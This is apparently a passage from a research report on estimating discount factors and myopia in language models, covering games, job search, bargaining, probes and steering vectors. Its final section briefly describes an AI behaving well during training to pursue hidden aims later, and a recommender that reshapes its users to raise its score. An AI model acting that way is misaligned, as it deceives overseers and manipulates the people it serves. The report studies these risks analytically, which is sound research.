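A board game shows how shallow planning can look like extreme discounting. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. For 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each chain of thought into a tree of the moves and replies that the model had considered. They then tested how well different uses of the tree predicted the model's actual move. In one version, the value of a position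 is

V = (1 − γ) × (score of the position itself) + γ × (value of the best continuation),

where the best continuation is the one that suits whoever moves next. At γ = 1 only the ends of the lines in the tree count, and at γ = 0 everything beyond the first move is irrelevant. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model they analysed.

Chen and colleagues call γ a discount factor, but impatience is an odd explanation for a low value here, since a win in three moves is worth as much as a win now. Failure to look ahead doesn't fully explain it either, because the models often wrote out later moves. To test whether those passages mattered, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and let the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When the researchers restored only the passages about the move itself and its immediate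 consequences, the choice changed in fewer than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper passages as well lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

This is good evidence that these models chose without using much of their own lookahead, at least in this game, but not evidence that they cared less about later positions. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines may be sensible if the model's predictions of distant positions are unreliable, much as in Gabaix and Laibson's theory of noisy forecasts. The result also means researchers can't establish a model's planning horizon just from how far ahead its chain of thought goes.

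### Why sequences of choices leave the discount factor open

Choices in a multi-step task do not generally reveal an agent's discount factor, even if the agent plans perfectly. John Rust stated this in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly what further information is needed to identify the discount factor in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002).

A two-period example shows the problem. A student decides every evening whether to study or rest, and studying makes the next day's exam go better, which is worth 2 units of utility. With the logistic choice rule from the first section and a precision of 1, the probability P of studying satisfies

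ln(P / (1 − P)) = c + δ × 2,

where c is how much more the student enjoys an evening of studying than an evening of rest. Suppose the student studies on 60% of evenings, so the left side is 0.41. If δ is 0.9, then c is −1.39, and the student dislikes studying but does it for the sake of the exam. If δ is 0, then c is 0.41, and the student mildly enjoys studying and gives the exam no weight. Both students study on exactly 60% of evenings, however long we watch them.

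Magnac and Thesmar prove that this holds in general. After making assumptions about the noise in choices and the utility of one reference option, a researcher can pick any discount factor and still find current utilities that reproduce the data. They credit Charles Manski with the corollary that any model of a forward-looking agent has the same implications for the data as some model of an agent with a discount factor of zero. Abbring and Daljord (2018) write in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that empirical researchers therefore usually fix the factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, or rely on convenient assumptions about the form of utility.

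A better solution is to change something that affects the future but not the present. If the exam counts half as much, studying tonight is just as pleasant, but its later benefit falls from 2 to 1. The student with a δ of 0.9 now studies on 38% of evenings, while the one with a δ of 0 still studies on 60%. The first student's log-odds of studying fall by 0.9 when the later benefit falls by 1, and the ratio of these two changes is the discount factor.

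The calculation is harder in longer problems because the value of the future itself depends on the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord show that one such comparison can leave several possible discount factors, though usually a finite number. It gives a single answer in optimal stopping problems, where the only decision is when to stop. Estimating present bias as well takes at least two comparisons, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) proposes using economic theory to restrict the shape of the payoff function.

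All this assumes that the agent understands the consequences of its choices, an assumption Magnac and Thesmar make explicit by giving agents perfect expectations. A student who never realised that studying helps with the exam would study just as often after the change, like the student with a δ of 0. Varying the future therefore separates the weight an agent puts on later consequences from its present tastes, but it doesn't show whether an agent that ignores those consequences is indifferent to them or failed to consider them.

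### The job-search experiment

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated discount factors for eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using an optimal stopping problem that the economist John McCall published in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker gets one job offer at a wage w. The worker can accept and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse, collect a benefit b and get a new offer the next day. The process also has a stated chance p of ending each day, which the prompt describes as the worker's chance of dying.

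As with doubtful payments, only the product of the worker's own discount factor δ and the chance of survival matters, d = δ × (1 − p). If utility equals income, the value of having an offer w is

v(w) = max( w / (1 − d), b + d × E[v(w′)] ).

The first term is the value of receiving w every day, and the second is the value of taking the benefit today and seeing tomorrow's offer w′. The best policy is to accept any wage above a reservation wage R, at which the two terms are equal. Setting them equal and solving for d gives

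d = (R − b) / (E[max(w′, R)] − b),

where E[max(w′, R)] is the average of tomorrow's offer, counting any offer below R as R. Suppose the benefit is $150 and offers follow a normal distribution with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50. A worker who accepts $211 but nothing less has an E[max(w′, R)] of about $226, so d is 61/76, or 0.80. More patient workers hold out for more.

The model has to behave like such a worker before this calculation makes sense. For each scenario, Cook and colleagues presented a schedule of wage offers and recorded which ones the model accepted. They then required three things:

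- A threshold had to fit the answers better than a constant probability of accepting, after a penalty for its extra parameters.
- The model had to accept more often above the threshold than below it.
- Errors had to make up less than half of the answers on each side.

Even then, the threshold might not correspond to any discount factor. No degree of impatience justifies accepting a permanent wage below the benefit, yet nearly all the models sometimes did so. Gemma 3, the largest model, almost always had a usable threshold, whereas the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly every offer. The reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version. For Phi 4 Reasoning, the regressions include 758 thresholds but only 324 discount factors. The discount factor estimates therefore describe the scenarios in which a model behaved most as the theory predicts, and leave out many of the hastiest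 acceptances.

Average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. For nearly every model, the estimates also varied widely across scenarios with the same description, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, even though a discount factor should stay constant when the wages change.

Taken literally, the averages imply extreme discounting. With a factor of 0.8 a day, $100 in 30 days is worth 12 cents now. *EconEvals* reports far lower discount rates, although it tested different models.

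A more basic reason not to call these factors patience is that the prompts specified the model's objective. In the job-search prompt, it was to maximise lifetime income. In the alternative versions, it was to accumulate as much money as possible, or the model's score was based on the total. A respondent that follows these instructions should count every day's income equally, apart from the chance that the process ends, so its δ should be 1 whatever its own preferences. A lower estimate means the model did not follow the instruction or failed to solve the problem.

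### Disguising the task as trading

Many models immediately recognised McCall's problem in early tests, so the researchers also disguised it. In one version, the model owns a good and receives offers from buyers. In another, it owns a security that pays a regular dividend and receives offers to swap the dividend for a larger or smaller regular payment.

The table shows discount factors calculated from the paper's regression, for scenarios where the benefit is no higher than the mean offer and the other quantities are at their averages. The last column gives the change in the reservation wage when the chance of ending rises by one standard deviation, with standard errors in brackets.

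| Model | Factor, security version | Factor, job-search version | Effect of a higher ending chance on the reservation wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.3 (1.0) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 | +1.1 (0.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 | +0.2 (0.9) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 | −1.0 (1.0) |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 | +0.5 (1.0) |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.4 (0.7) |
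| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 | +5.6 (1.9) |

Disguising the job search as trade in a security lowered the discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and raised it by 0.52 for OLMo 2. Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the academic literature makes most models appear more patient and makes Phi 4 and OLMo 2 appear less patient, though they allow for other interpretations. Recognition of the job search can't be the whole explanation, because both disguises hide it and Phi 4 still responded to them differently. Its factor was 0.58 when it traded a security but about 0.24 when it sold a good, which is much closer to its factor in the job search. The disguises also changed how the prompt described offers and what happened when the process ended.

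### What the chance of ending shows

Raising the stated chance that the process ends makes the future less valuable without changing today's wage or benefit, which is the kind of change identification requires. A worker who takes the future into account should accept lower wages as that chance rises. The next table shows how much lower, using the benefit and offers from the earlier example.

| Worker's own discount factor δ | Reservation wage, 1% daily chance of ending | Reservation wage, 10% daily chance of ending |
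|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $161 | $160 |
| 0.5 | $181 | $177 |
| 0.8 | $209 | $201 |
| 1 | $278 | $229 |

For most of the models, the reservation wage barely changed with the probability that the process would end. Only OLMo 2's response was statistically significant, and its reservation wage rose when the process was more likely to end. By contrast, a one-standard-deviation rise in the mean offer raised every model's reservation wage, by $24 to $48.

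A very impatient worker would also barely respond to the ending chance, because the future matters so little to them. That could explain Phi 4's result in the job search, where its discount factor was about 0.2. It is a poor explanation for Gemma 3, whose factor in the same version was about 0.8, unless the ending chance varied very little between scenarios. More likely, the models largely left the ending chance out of their decisions.

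If so, the estimate of δ depends on a number that the model did not use. Suppose a model holds out for $211 whatever the daily chance of ending, so that d is always 0.80. A researcher who divides d by the chance of survival gets a δ of 0.81 when that daily chance is 1%, 0.89 when it is 10%, and 1 when it is 20%. The model would seem to become perfectly patient as the chance of ending rose, though its behavior had not changed.

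A model could produce much of the pattern without any discounting by simply accepting every offer above the mean. In the example, its reservation wage would always be $200, and the formula would give a d of 0.83 if the benefit is $100, 0.71 if it is $150 and 0.50 if it is $180. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 came close to this rule. Their reservation wages rose by $47 and $48 with a one-standard-deviation rise in the mean offer, but by only about $4 with the same relative rise in the benefit. As the rule predicts, their estimated discount factors fell when the benefit rose and increased when the mean offer rose. Gemma 3 did not follow this rule, since it responded about equally to the benefit and the mean offer, but it too could have combined the two without considering how long the job would last.

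The experiment therefore provides good evidence that several models use an orderly threshold. It does not show that the threshold comes from weighing future income, so we can't treat the fitted factor as a measure of patience. A researcher could check by telling the model the expected total income from accepting and from waiting. If the model then chose the higher total, the low factor came from poor planning. If it still preferred the quicker income, that would be better evidence of discounting, though the model would also be disobeying the instruction to maximise the total.

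### Estimating planning and patience together

Researchers can fit a model that includes planning errors instead of assuming perfect planning. Abels and colleagues did this with three two-player games in which self-interest, the partner's interest and the environment can conflict. In the public goods game, players contribute tokens to a common pot. In the collective-risk game, they may lose part of what they keep if their joint contributions fall below a threshold. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

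The probability of each action is

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε/11.

P_full is the probability that an agent would choose the action if it planned over all remaining rounds with a discount factor δ. P_one is the probability if it considers only the current round, and ω is how often it does so. Both probabilities depend on the precision of choice and on a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. As before, ε is the lapse rate, and each decision has 11 possible actions.

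Suppose that in one of these games, each token a player puts into the common pot returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4 by contributing. If the partner copies the player's last move, the contribution also brings the player 0.8 tokens in the next round. A selfish player should then contribute if its discount factor δ is above 0.5, except in the final round, which has no later benefit. If the partner's contribution is fixed, a selfish player should never contribute, and only concern for the partner or the environment would justify doing so. Comparing early rounds with final ones, and partners who react with partners who don't, therefore helps to distinguish foresight from generosity.

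| To be estimated | Most informative comparison |
|---|---|
| Precision and lapses | repeated answers to the same scenario, with large and small stakes |
| Repetition | first rounds, which have no previous action, against later ones |
| Concern for the partner or the environment | final rounds, where planning has no effect |
| Attention to later rounds, from any cause | early against final rounds, with a partner who reacts |
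| Discounting apart from one-step planning | small against large later benefits |

The last comparison can distinguish discounting from shallow planning only in intermediate cases. Suppose two players are selfish and precise. One has a δ of 0.7, and the other has a δ of 1 but plans only one step ahead in 30% of decisions. If contributing costs 0.4 and brings 0.8 in the next round, the discounting player always contributes and the other contributes 70% of the time. If the later benefit falls to 0.5, the discounting player stops contributing, while the other still contributes 70% of the time. But the behavior of a player who always ignores later rounds fits a δ of 0 and an ω of 1 equally well.

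The priors do not settle that case either. Abels and colleagues gave δ a prior distribution with a mean of 0.8 and ω its mirror image, with a mean of 0.2, so they treated complete impatience and complete one-step planning as equally unlikely beforehand. If ω is close to 1, δ has almost no effect on the predicted choices, so its estimate moves towards the prior mean of 0.8. A model that never planned ahead could then appear patient to anyone who looked at δ alone.

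The full model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. This supports allowing for imperfect decisions, but none of the paper's main comparisons removes discounting alone, so the improvement can't be attributed to δ. Parameters fitted in one game also predicted choices in another fairly well. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that assumed the language model would act optimally on its instructed priorities. Some regularities in how these language models decide therefore carry over between tasks, at least when the games are short and the partner's rule is known.

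### Do answers to standard questions predict play?

Abels and colleagues also gave their three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, 15 sets of standard choice tasks outside the games. Ten were established instruments and five were new. Most stated the consequences of each option, like the dated choices in earlier sections, so the models did not have to plan in those.

Without a persona, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the choice tasks. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was much lower than in the choice tasks. The researchers used the answers from the choice tasks to predict the models' choices in the final round of each game. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. Shallow planning can't explain this gap, since a final round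 has no later consequences to overlook.

Personas narrowed the difference between the choice tasks and the games but did not remove it. Across the personas, estimates from the choice tasks correlated at 0.83 with the instructed priorities, close to the 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. But when the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, so that full compliance would mean a weight of 1 on it, the estimated weight was 0.95 in the choice tasks and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

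These tasks measured concern for other people, equality and the environment, not patience, so the result bears on discounting only indirectly. Answers about time preferences might predict play better than answers about generosity do, especially if generous answers partly reflect training to sound considerate. Still, the final-round result weakens the assumption that a model's one-shot answer reveals a preference that will guide its actions, even when planning is not an obstacle.

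A direct test would estimate a discount factor from a model's choices between dated rewards, then use it to predict how much the model invests in the early rounds of a game with a partner who reacts. Both parts would need to use the same kind of points and count delays in rounds, because a monthly discount factor for dollars gives no definite prediction of the next move in a game. Running the game with and without a table of later consequences would show how much of any failure came from shallow planning.

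## Testing the measures on preferences that were set or shifted on purpose

A researcher who estimates a model's discount factor normally has nothing to check the estimate against, because nobody knows the true value or whether the model has one. In a positive control, the researcher gives the model a known discount factor, runs the task as usual and checks whether the estimate matches it. For example, a prompt could tell the model to apply a factor of 0.90 for each month of delay. The model should then require $111 in one month, or $188 in six, in place of $100 today. If the estimate is near 0.90, the task can detect a discount factor when the model uses one. If it is 0.70, there is little reason to trust the same task's estimate for a model without instructions.

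Experimental economists use a similar method with people, called induced value, which Vernon Smith described in 1976. An experimenter who promises to buy a token back for $5 gives the participant a reason to value it at $5, whatever they think of the token itself. This works as long as participants want more money and that desire outweighs their other motives. An experimenter could induce a discount factor by cutting a payment by 10% for every round that the participant waits. The rounds take minutes, so the participant's own patience hardly matters.

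A language model receives no payment, so only the instruction can induce it to adopt a given discount factor. If the task fails to recover that factor, the task may have distorted it or the model may never have adopted it. To tell which, the researcher can first run the task on a short program that applies V = A × δ^D exactly, so that any error in the estimate comes from the task. The eight-row price list that Mazyaki and colleagues used would fail this test, because it scores a perfectly patient respondent at 0.95 instead of 1. Their instruction to be "future-oriented" also specified only a direction, so there was no exact value to recover.

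Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on chosen examples, can also set a model's discount factor. A researcher could train a model on the choices of a simulated person with a factor of 0.95, then test it in both the trained format and a new one. The number never appears in the prompt, so the model can't copy it into a formula. If the test recovered 0.95 only in the trained format, the model would have learned a set of answers instead of a weight on later rewards.

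Two experiments from the previous section gave models preferences, although they were not designed as positive controls. In the job-search task, Cook and colleagues told models to maximise lifetime income, which implies a discount factor of 1, but the estimated factors were well below that. Abels and colleagues had more success with social priorities. Their estimates from the games correlated strongly with the priorities they had assigned, so the estimates ranked the priorities well, but the levels could still be wrong.

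### Stated discount factors in bargaining

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, wrote discount factors into the prompt. A buyer and a seller took turns making offers on a quantity of goods and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each agent's payoff was its profit multiplied by its discount factor, δ, once for every round after the first, and both agents knew both factors. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

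In bargaining theory, the more patient side gets the better deal because rejecting an offer costs it less. Ariel Rubinstein worked out the division in 1982 for two sides with no private information. If each side opens half of the negotiations, the buyer's average share of the joint profit is

(1 − δ_S) × (1 + δ_B) / (2 × (1 − δ_B × δ_S)),

where δ_B is the buyer's factor and δ_S the seller's. The benchmarks that Liang and Xu calculated also allow for the buyer's private information, but they are within about two percentage points of this formula. Liang and Xu did not try to recover the planted factors. Running Rubinstein's formula backwards gives a rough idea of what a researcher would have inferred from the models' behavior.

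| Stated factors (buyer, seller) | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share | Factor implied by the actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% | buyer 0.91 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% | buyer 0.90 |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% | buyer 0.85 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% | seller 0.77 |

The method recovers the stated discount factor only in the first row, where an even split is also the right answer. Cutting the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share did not change. With a stated factor of 0.4, the agents bargained as if it were about 0.8.

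The agents responded somewhat to the discount factors. They settled faster when one side was impatient, in 2.63 rounds on average with factors of 0.4 and 0.9, compared with 3.39 rounds when both factors were 0.9. Deleting all mention of discounting from the prompt lengthened the negotiations further, to 4.02 rounds. But the theoretical average is 1.25 rounds, and a buyer with a factor of 0.4 that settles in the third round keeps only 16% of its profit.

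A preference for equal division explains some of this, since all nine models ended up closer to an even split than theory predicts. The pull towards the middle can't be fixed, though, because the gap from 50% disappeared in the second row, shrank by about three-quarters in the third and halved in the fourth. A fixed pull would shrink every gap by the same proportion.

Every model received the same four pairs of discount factors, but buyers took an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The companies ranked in the same order when the prompt left out discounting. A researcher who did not know the planted factors might have concluded that Alibaba's buyers were unusually patient.

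Liang and Xu also asked which discount factor a firm should give its agent if the firm's true factor is 0.9. In Rubinstein's theory, a lower factor only weakens the agent's position. Stating a factor below 0.9 did reduce sellers' earnings on average for all nine models, but five of the nine earned more as buyers. The stated factor evidently changed these agents' bargaining in other ways, perhaps by making them settle sooner.

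Bargaining is a hard test because an agent has to anticipate its opponent as well as discount its own profit. The results show that the division of profit is a poor measure of a model's discount factor, even when the prompt states the factor. These models might still apply a stated factor correctly to a choice between $100 today and $110 in a month.

### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers can also try to shift a preference from inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, for instance to tell whether a passage is about the short term or the long term. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model might not use it.

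To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they copy activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another and see how far the answer changes. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h → h + m × v.

Reversing the sign of m pushes the model in the opposite direction. Researchers often calculate v by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for the opposite kind.

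Unlike a stated discount factor, a steering vector does not set patience to a known level, so no value of m can be matched to a discount factor of, say, 0.95. Steering can therefore test whether a measure moves in the expected direction and whether other measures stay the same, but not whether the estimate is accurate.

### Where Qwen3-4B represents the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied all three techniques to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They trained probes on pairs of options, one short-term and one long-term, that contain no words for time. In one pair, an organization can focus on "firefighting and troubleshooting" or on "culture-building and capability development". The best probe, at layer 26 of 36, classified 99.2% of new examples correctly.

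Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored about 50%, which shows that the real probes were not fitting noise. It doesn't show that they had found a concept of time, because a probe that detected only differences in vocabulary would pass the same check. The probe already scored about 80% at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. The layer-26 probe also scored above 95% on a second set of options, which did mention dates and deadlines, and this is better evidence for a shared concept.

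The patching experiment used 71 pairs of investment prompts. The largest effect came from a single component at layer 24 that moves information between words. Replacing its output with its output from the other prompt in the pair removed about 56% of the difference between the model's two answers. Based on this and the other methods, the paper places temporal preference in layers 17 to 35, just over half of the model.

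"Temporal preference" may be too specific a name for what these layers do. Both prompts stated a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in only 10. In most of these pairs, a component could therefore matter because it carries the deadline to the answer, not because it weighs money against delay. The layer-24 component was also important in a task that involved no choice, where the model only had to say whether a goal such as cooking dinner was short-term or long-term. And a probe for an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, scored about 95% across layers 19 to 31.

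To build the steering vector, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the immediate options from those for the long-term options, using 300 of the pairs without time words. In a test on 20 new forced choices, the vector worked best at layer 22, where it multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4. The unsteered score implies a 54% probability of choosing that option, which steering would raise to 80%. Negative values of m pushed choices the other way. Steering also shifted the model's advice in open-ended answers between emergency measures and long-range strategy.

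This is good evidence that the vector affects the choices, but the push was strong. It was about 1.65 times the average gap between the two kinds of option at the layer where the researchers measured it, and the text got worse when they pushed a little harder. The vector could also represent a liking for answers that sound ambitious or strategic, since those were usually the long-term ones. The researchers acknowledge that it may capture features that merely accompany temporal preference.

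### Transfer to dated payments

A choice between firefighting and culture-building has no amounts or delays, so it can't yield a discount rate. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* went on to test dated payments. The researchers found a short-term versus long-term direction in the larger Qwen3-32B by training probes on its answers to temporal choices. They then steered the model along that direction as it answered a separate set of monetary choices that varied both the reward and the delay. Steering strongly shifted the indifference point between the smaller-sooner and larger-later payments in both directions.

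The transfer makes it less likely that the vector only represents the wording of the original options. But the vector could still produce what looks like patience in other ways, such as by favoring larger numbers, or by favoring the second option if the later payment came second.

Moderate steering also improved the model's score on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which models plan trips. Valuing later rewards more should not by itself improve trip planning, so the vector may make the model work through consequences more thoroughly. That could change its monetary choices without changing how much it values the future.

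Measuring how the shift varies with the delay would help to decide between some of these explanations. Suppose a model starts with a monthly discount factor of 0.90. One vector raises the factor to 0.95, and another makes any later payment about 5.6% more attractive, whatever the delay.

| Required in place of $100 today | In 1 month | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | $111 | $354 |
| Vector that raises the factor to 0.95 | $105 | $185 |
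| Vector that favors the later payment by 5.6% | $105 | $335 |

At one month, the two vectors have the same effect. Only the longer delay reveals that the second leaves the discount factor unchanged.

### When a risk vector changes the discount rate

Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, steered several models with a vector for risk instead of time. They used prompts that elicit cautious or risk-seeking responses to find a vector that ordered the models' lottery choices. Steering a model towards risk-seeking lowered its implied discount rate, and steering it towards caution raised the rate. They cite the opposite pattern in people, whose risk aversion correlates positively with patience.

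They interpret this as a single internal dimension governing both risk and time preferences. But utility curvature would produce the same result even if steering didn't change time preference. If a model with utility A^α has a true discount rate of 10% a year, a calculation that assumes linear utility gives 21% when α is 0.5, 10% when α is 1 and 6.6% when α is 1.5, which makes the model risk-seeking. Less concern about whether the later payment will arrive would also lower the calculated rate.

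The results for people and for the model could differ in sign even if risk and time preferences interacted in the same way in both. A correlation in human data compares different people, who may differ in income, education and much else, while steering changes one thing inside the same model.

Leng and Nguyen checked whether the vector disturbed economic choices in general. It had only a weak effect on how models divided money with another person, and the effect depended on the model. That rules out a general disturbance. But dividing money involves neither risk nor delay, so this check can't separate an effect on risk preferences from an effect on time preferences. An estimate of α at each steering strength would be more informative.

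Cook and colleagues compared risk tolerance and patience directly. They built each of their "control vectors" from pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. In their experiment on sharing money, for example, one prompt began "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and its partner began "You are a fair and equitable agent." For the job-search task, they made separate vectors for patience and risk tolerance because the process could end on any day, so a model might treat waiting as a risk.

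The two vectors were about equally effective, so the experiment cannot be used to tell whether the models treated the problem as one of patience or of risk. Results also varied greatly between models. The risk vector moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, whereas Gemma 3's hardly changed at any steering strength. Gemma 3 may still have the preference. Cook and colleagues suspect that some models represent preferences too diffusely for one vector to capture.

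The risk vector's effect on Phi 4 probably did not come from the stated chance of ending, which had almost no influence on that model's reservation wages. Waiting is also a gamble because tomorrow's offer is random. Researchers could remove both risks by announcing tomorrow's offer in advance and eliminating the chance of ending. A vector that acts only on risk should then lose its effect, while one that acts on patience should keep it. Researchers should also check how similar the two vectors are, because if they point in nearly the same direction, researchers could not tell them apart with any task.

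Steering can therefore show that a change in the activations causes a change in the answer. A comparison with random vectors of the same length could show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Neither result would show that the cause is a preference about time, since a push towards risk, larger numbers or more careful planning could produce the same choice. The results also wouldn't show that the model relies on this direction without steering.

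### A combined test

The controls for order, curvature, risk, complexity and role work best together, because each possible explanation of the model's choices then predicts a different pattern of answers. Suppose a model chooses between 100 credits today and a larger number in six months, for a recipient who cannot save, trade or borrow against them. The prompt lists the earlier payment first, and the researcher varies the later payment and finds that the model is indifferent at 136 credits.

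That answer fits a discount factor of 0.95 a month, but six very different models could give it:

- The first has linear utility and a monthly factor of 0.95.
- The second is perfectly patient, but chooses the second option only if it is worth 36% more than the first.
- The third has square-root utility and a monthly factor of about 0.975.
- The fourth is perfectly patient but assumes a 5% chance each month that the payment will fall through.
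- The fifth has a factor of 0.95 but treats any long series of steps as if there were six.
- The sixth reports what it thinks a typical adult would require.

The table gives the number of credits at which each model would be indifferent. In every row except the third, the 100 credits come first.

| Question | Discount factor of 0.95 | Favors first option | Curved utility | Doubts delivery | Miscounts steps | Forecasts adults |
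|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in 6 months | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| Payment in 12 months | 185 | 136 | 185 | 185 | 136 | 185 |
| Payment in 6 months, listed first | 136 | 74 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| Payment in 6 months, delivery certain | 136 | 136 | 136 | 100 | 136 | 136 |
| 50% chance of a prize today | 200 | 272 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Payment today, after 12 cuts of 5% | 185 | 252 | 185 | 185 | 136 | 185 |
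| Payment in 6 months; a survey says adults require 120 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 120 |
| Payment in 6 months, with a stated factor of 0.90 | 188 | 256 | 354 | 256 | 188 | 188 |

The last row contains the planted factor. A researcher who assumed linear utility and no other influences would recover 0.90 from an answer of 188, but about 0.86 from 256 and 0.81 from 354. The size of the error shows how much position, doubt or curvature distorts the estimate. Miscounting goes unnoticed at six months, so the researcher should also plant the factor at twelve months, where the correct answer is 354 but the model that miscounts would still give 188.

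Testing a model with a planted factor can't replace the tests in the other rows. The sixth model would follow the instruction perfectly, even though its original answer was a forecast of other people's choices. A model that can apply a formula supplied in the prompt might not use one otherwise. The estimate for the uninstructed model is credible only if its answers in the first seven rows also match the first column.

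Real models will probably mix several of these patterns. The researcher would then fit all the parameters together, as Abels and colleagues did for games, and use the planted versions to check that the fit returns known values. The test would take 6,400 short conversations, with ten amounts in each of the eight rows, both orders, both assignments of letters, and 20 answers for each combination. As a further control, the prompt could mention 0.90 as an irrelevant fact, such as the share of customers who pay by card. If that also moved the answers, the model would be reacting to the number rather than its meaning.

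The same questions can help show whether a steering vector changes the discount factor or the curvature of utility. If a vector raised α from 0.5 to 1 in the model with curved utility, the six-month answer would fall from 136 to 117 credits, which looks like greater patience. But the prize required in the gamble would also fall, from 400 to 200. A vector that raised only the discount factor would lower the six-month answer and leave the required prize at 400.

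## What would show that a model is or is not myopic

If a model's answers passed all the tests in the previous sections and fit a discount factor of 0.95 a month, we would know how heavily it weights later payments. We still wouldn't know whether it is myopic, because researchers use that word for at least six different things, only one of which is a low weight on later outcomes.

### Six meanings of one word

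| Meaning | A system is myopic if | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting | it gives later outcomes little weight | choices between dated outcomes |
| Short planning horizon | it works out only a few steps | choices with and without the later consequences spelled out |
| Concern only for the next token | it never accepts a worse next word to make later words easier | cases where the two conflict |
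| Concern only for the current episode | nothing after the present task or conversation matters to it | sacrifices that pay off only in a later task |
| Training that ignores effects | nothing its outputs bring about affects how it is trained | the training procedure |
| Optimization for immediate approval | its training rewards what users like at the time | the training signal, and how users fare months later |

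A system can be myopic in one of these senses and far-sighted in another. For example, a language model completing the written record of a chess game may have no objective beyond predicting the next token. To predict a strong player's move well, it still has to plan several moves ahead, working out the replies that the player would have considered.

Ordinary language models are not strictly myopic, even when predicting the next token. Training minimizes the total prediction error over a passage, and the calculations at later tokens reuse results from earlier ones. Training can therefore shape the processing of an early token to help predict a later one, even if this makes the prediction in between slightly worse. But training on existing text ignores the effects of the model's outputs. A wrong guess does not change which token comes next in the passage, so the model cannot reduce its error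 by steering towards text that is easier to predict. A model trained this way could still write a convincing decades-long scheme for a character.

Caring only about the current episode also differs from discounting. An agent might value every point in a thousand-step task equally, however late it comes, and care about nothing after the task ends. An experimenter who asked only about rewards within the task would measure a discount factor of 1 and miss the agent's myopia.

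### Why researchers have wanted myopic systems

In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger call agents that give no weight to the future "time-limited myopic". (They say such agents have a discount rate of zero, but in this report's terms the discount factor is zero.) Their main example is an agent that imitates a human one step at a time. If the human would act safely, a perfect imitation would too, and the agent has no reason to imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier.

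The same reasoning seems to rule out some kinds of deception. A system whose aims differ from its developers' might behave well during training so that it can pursue its own aims afterwards. The forum version of the post, *Open Problems with Myopia*, describes this as giving up reward now for reward later, which an agent that gives the future no weight should never do. However, it adds that this protection can fail in several ways, that training an agent myopically is not enough to make it think myopically, and that nobody has yet defined myopic thinking precisely.

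A more immediate worry is that systems will improve their performance by changing people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning its users' tastes or by making its audience more predictable, perhaps by driving away users who are hard to predict. Changing the audience raises the score only later, so a learner with a discount factor of zero should have no incentive to do it.

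### A discount factor of zero that looks like patience

Krueger and colleagues tested this reasoning with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point in the next round. An agent that understands the game should therefore cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5. The researchers set the factor to zero, so their agents should have learned to defect.

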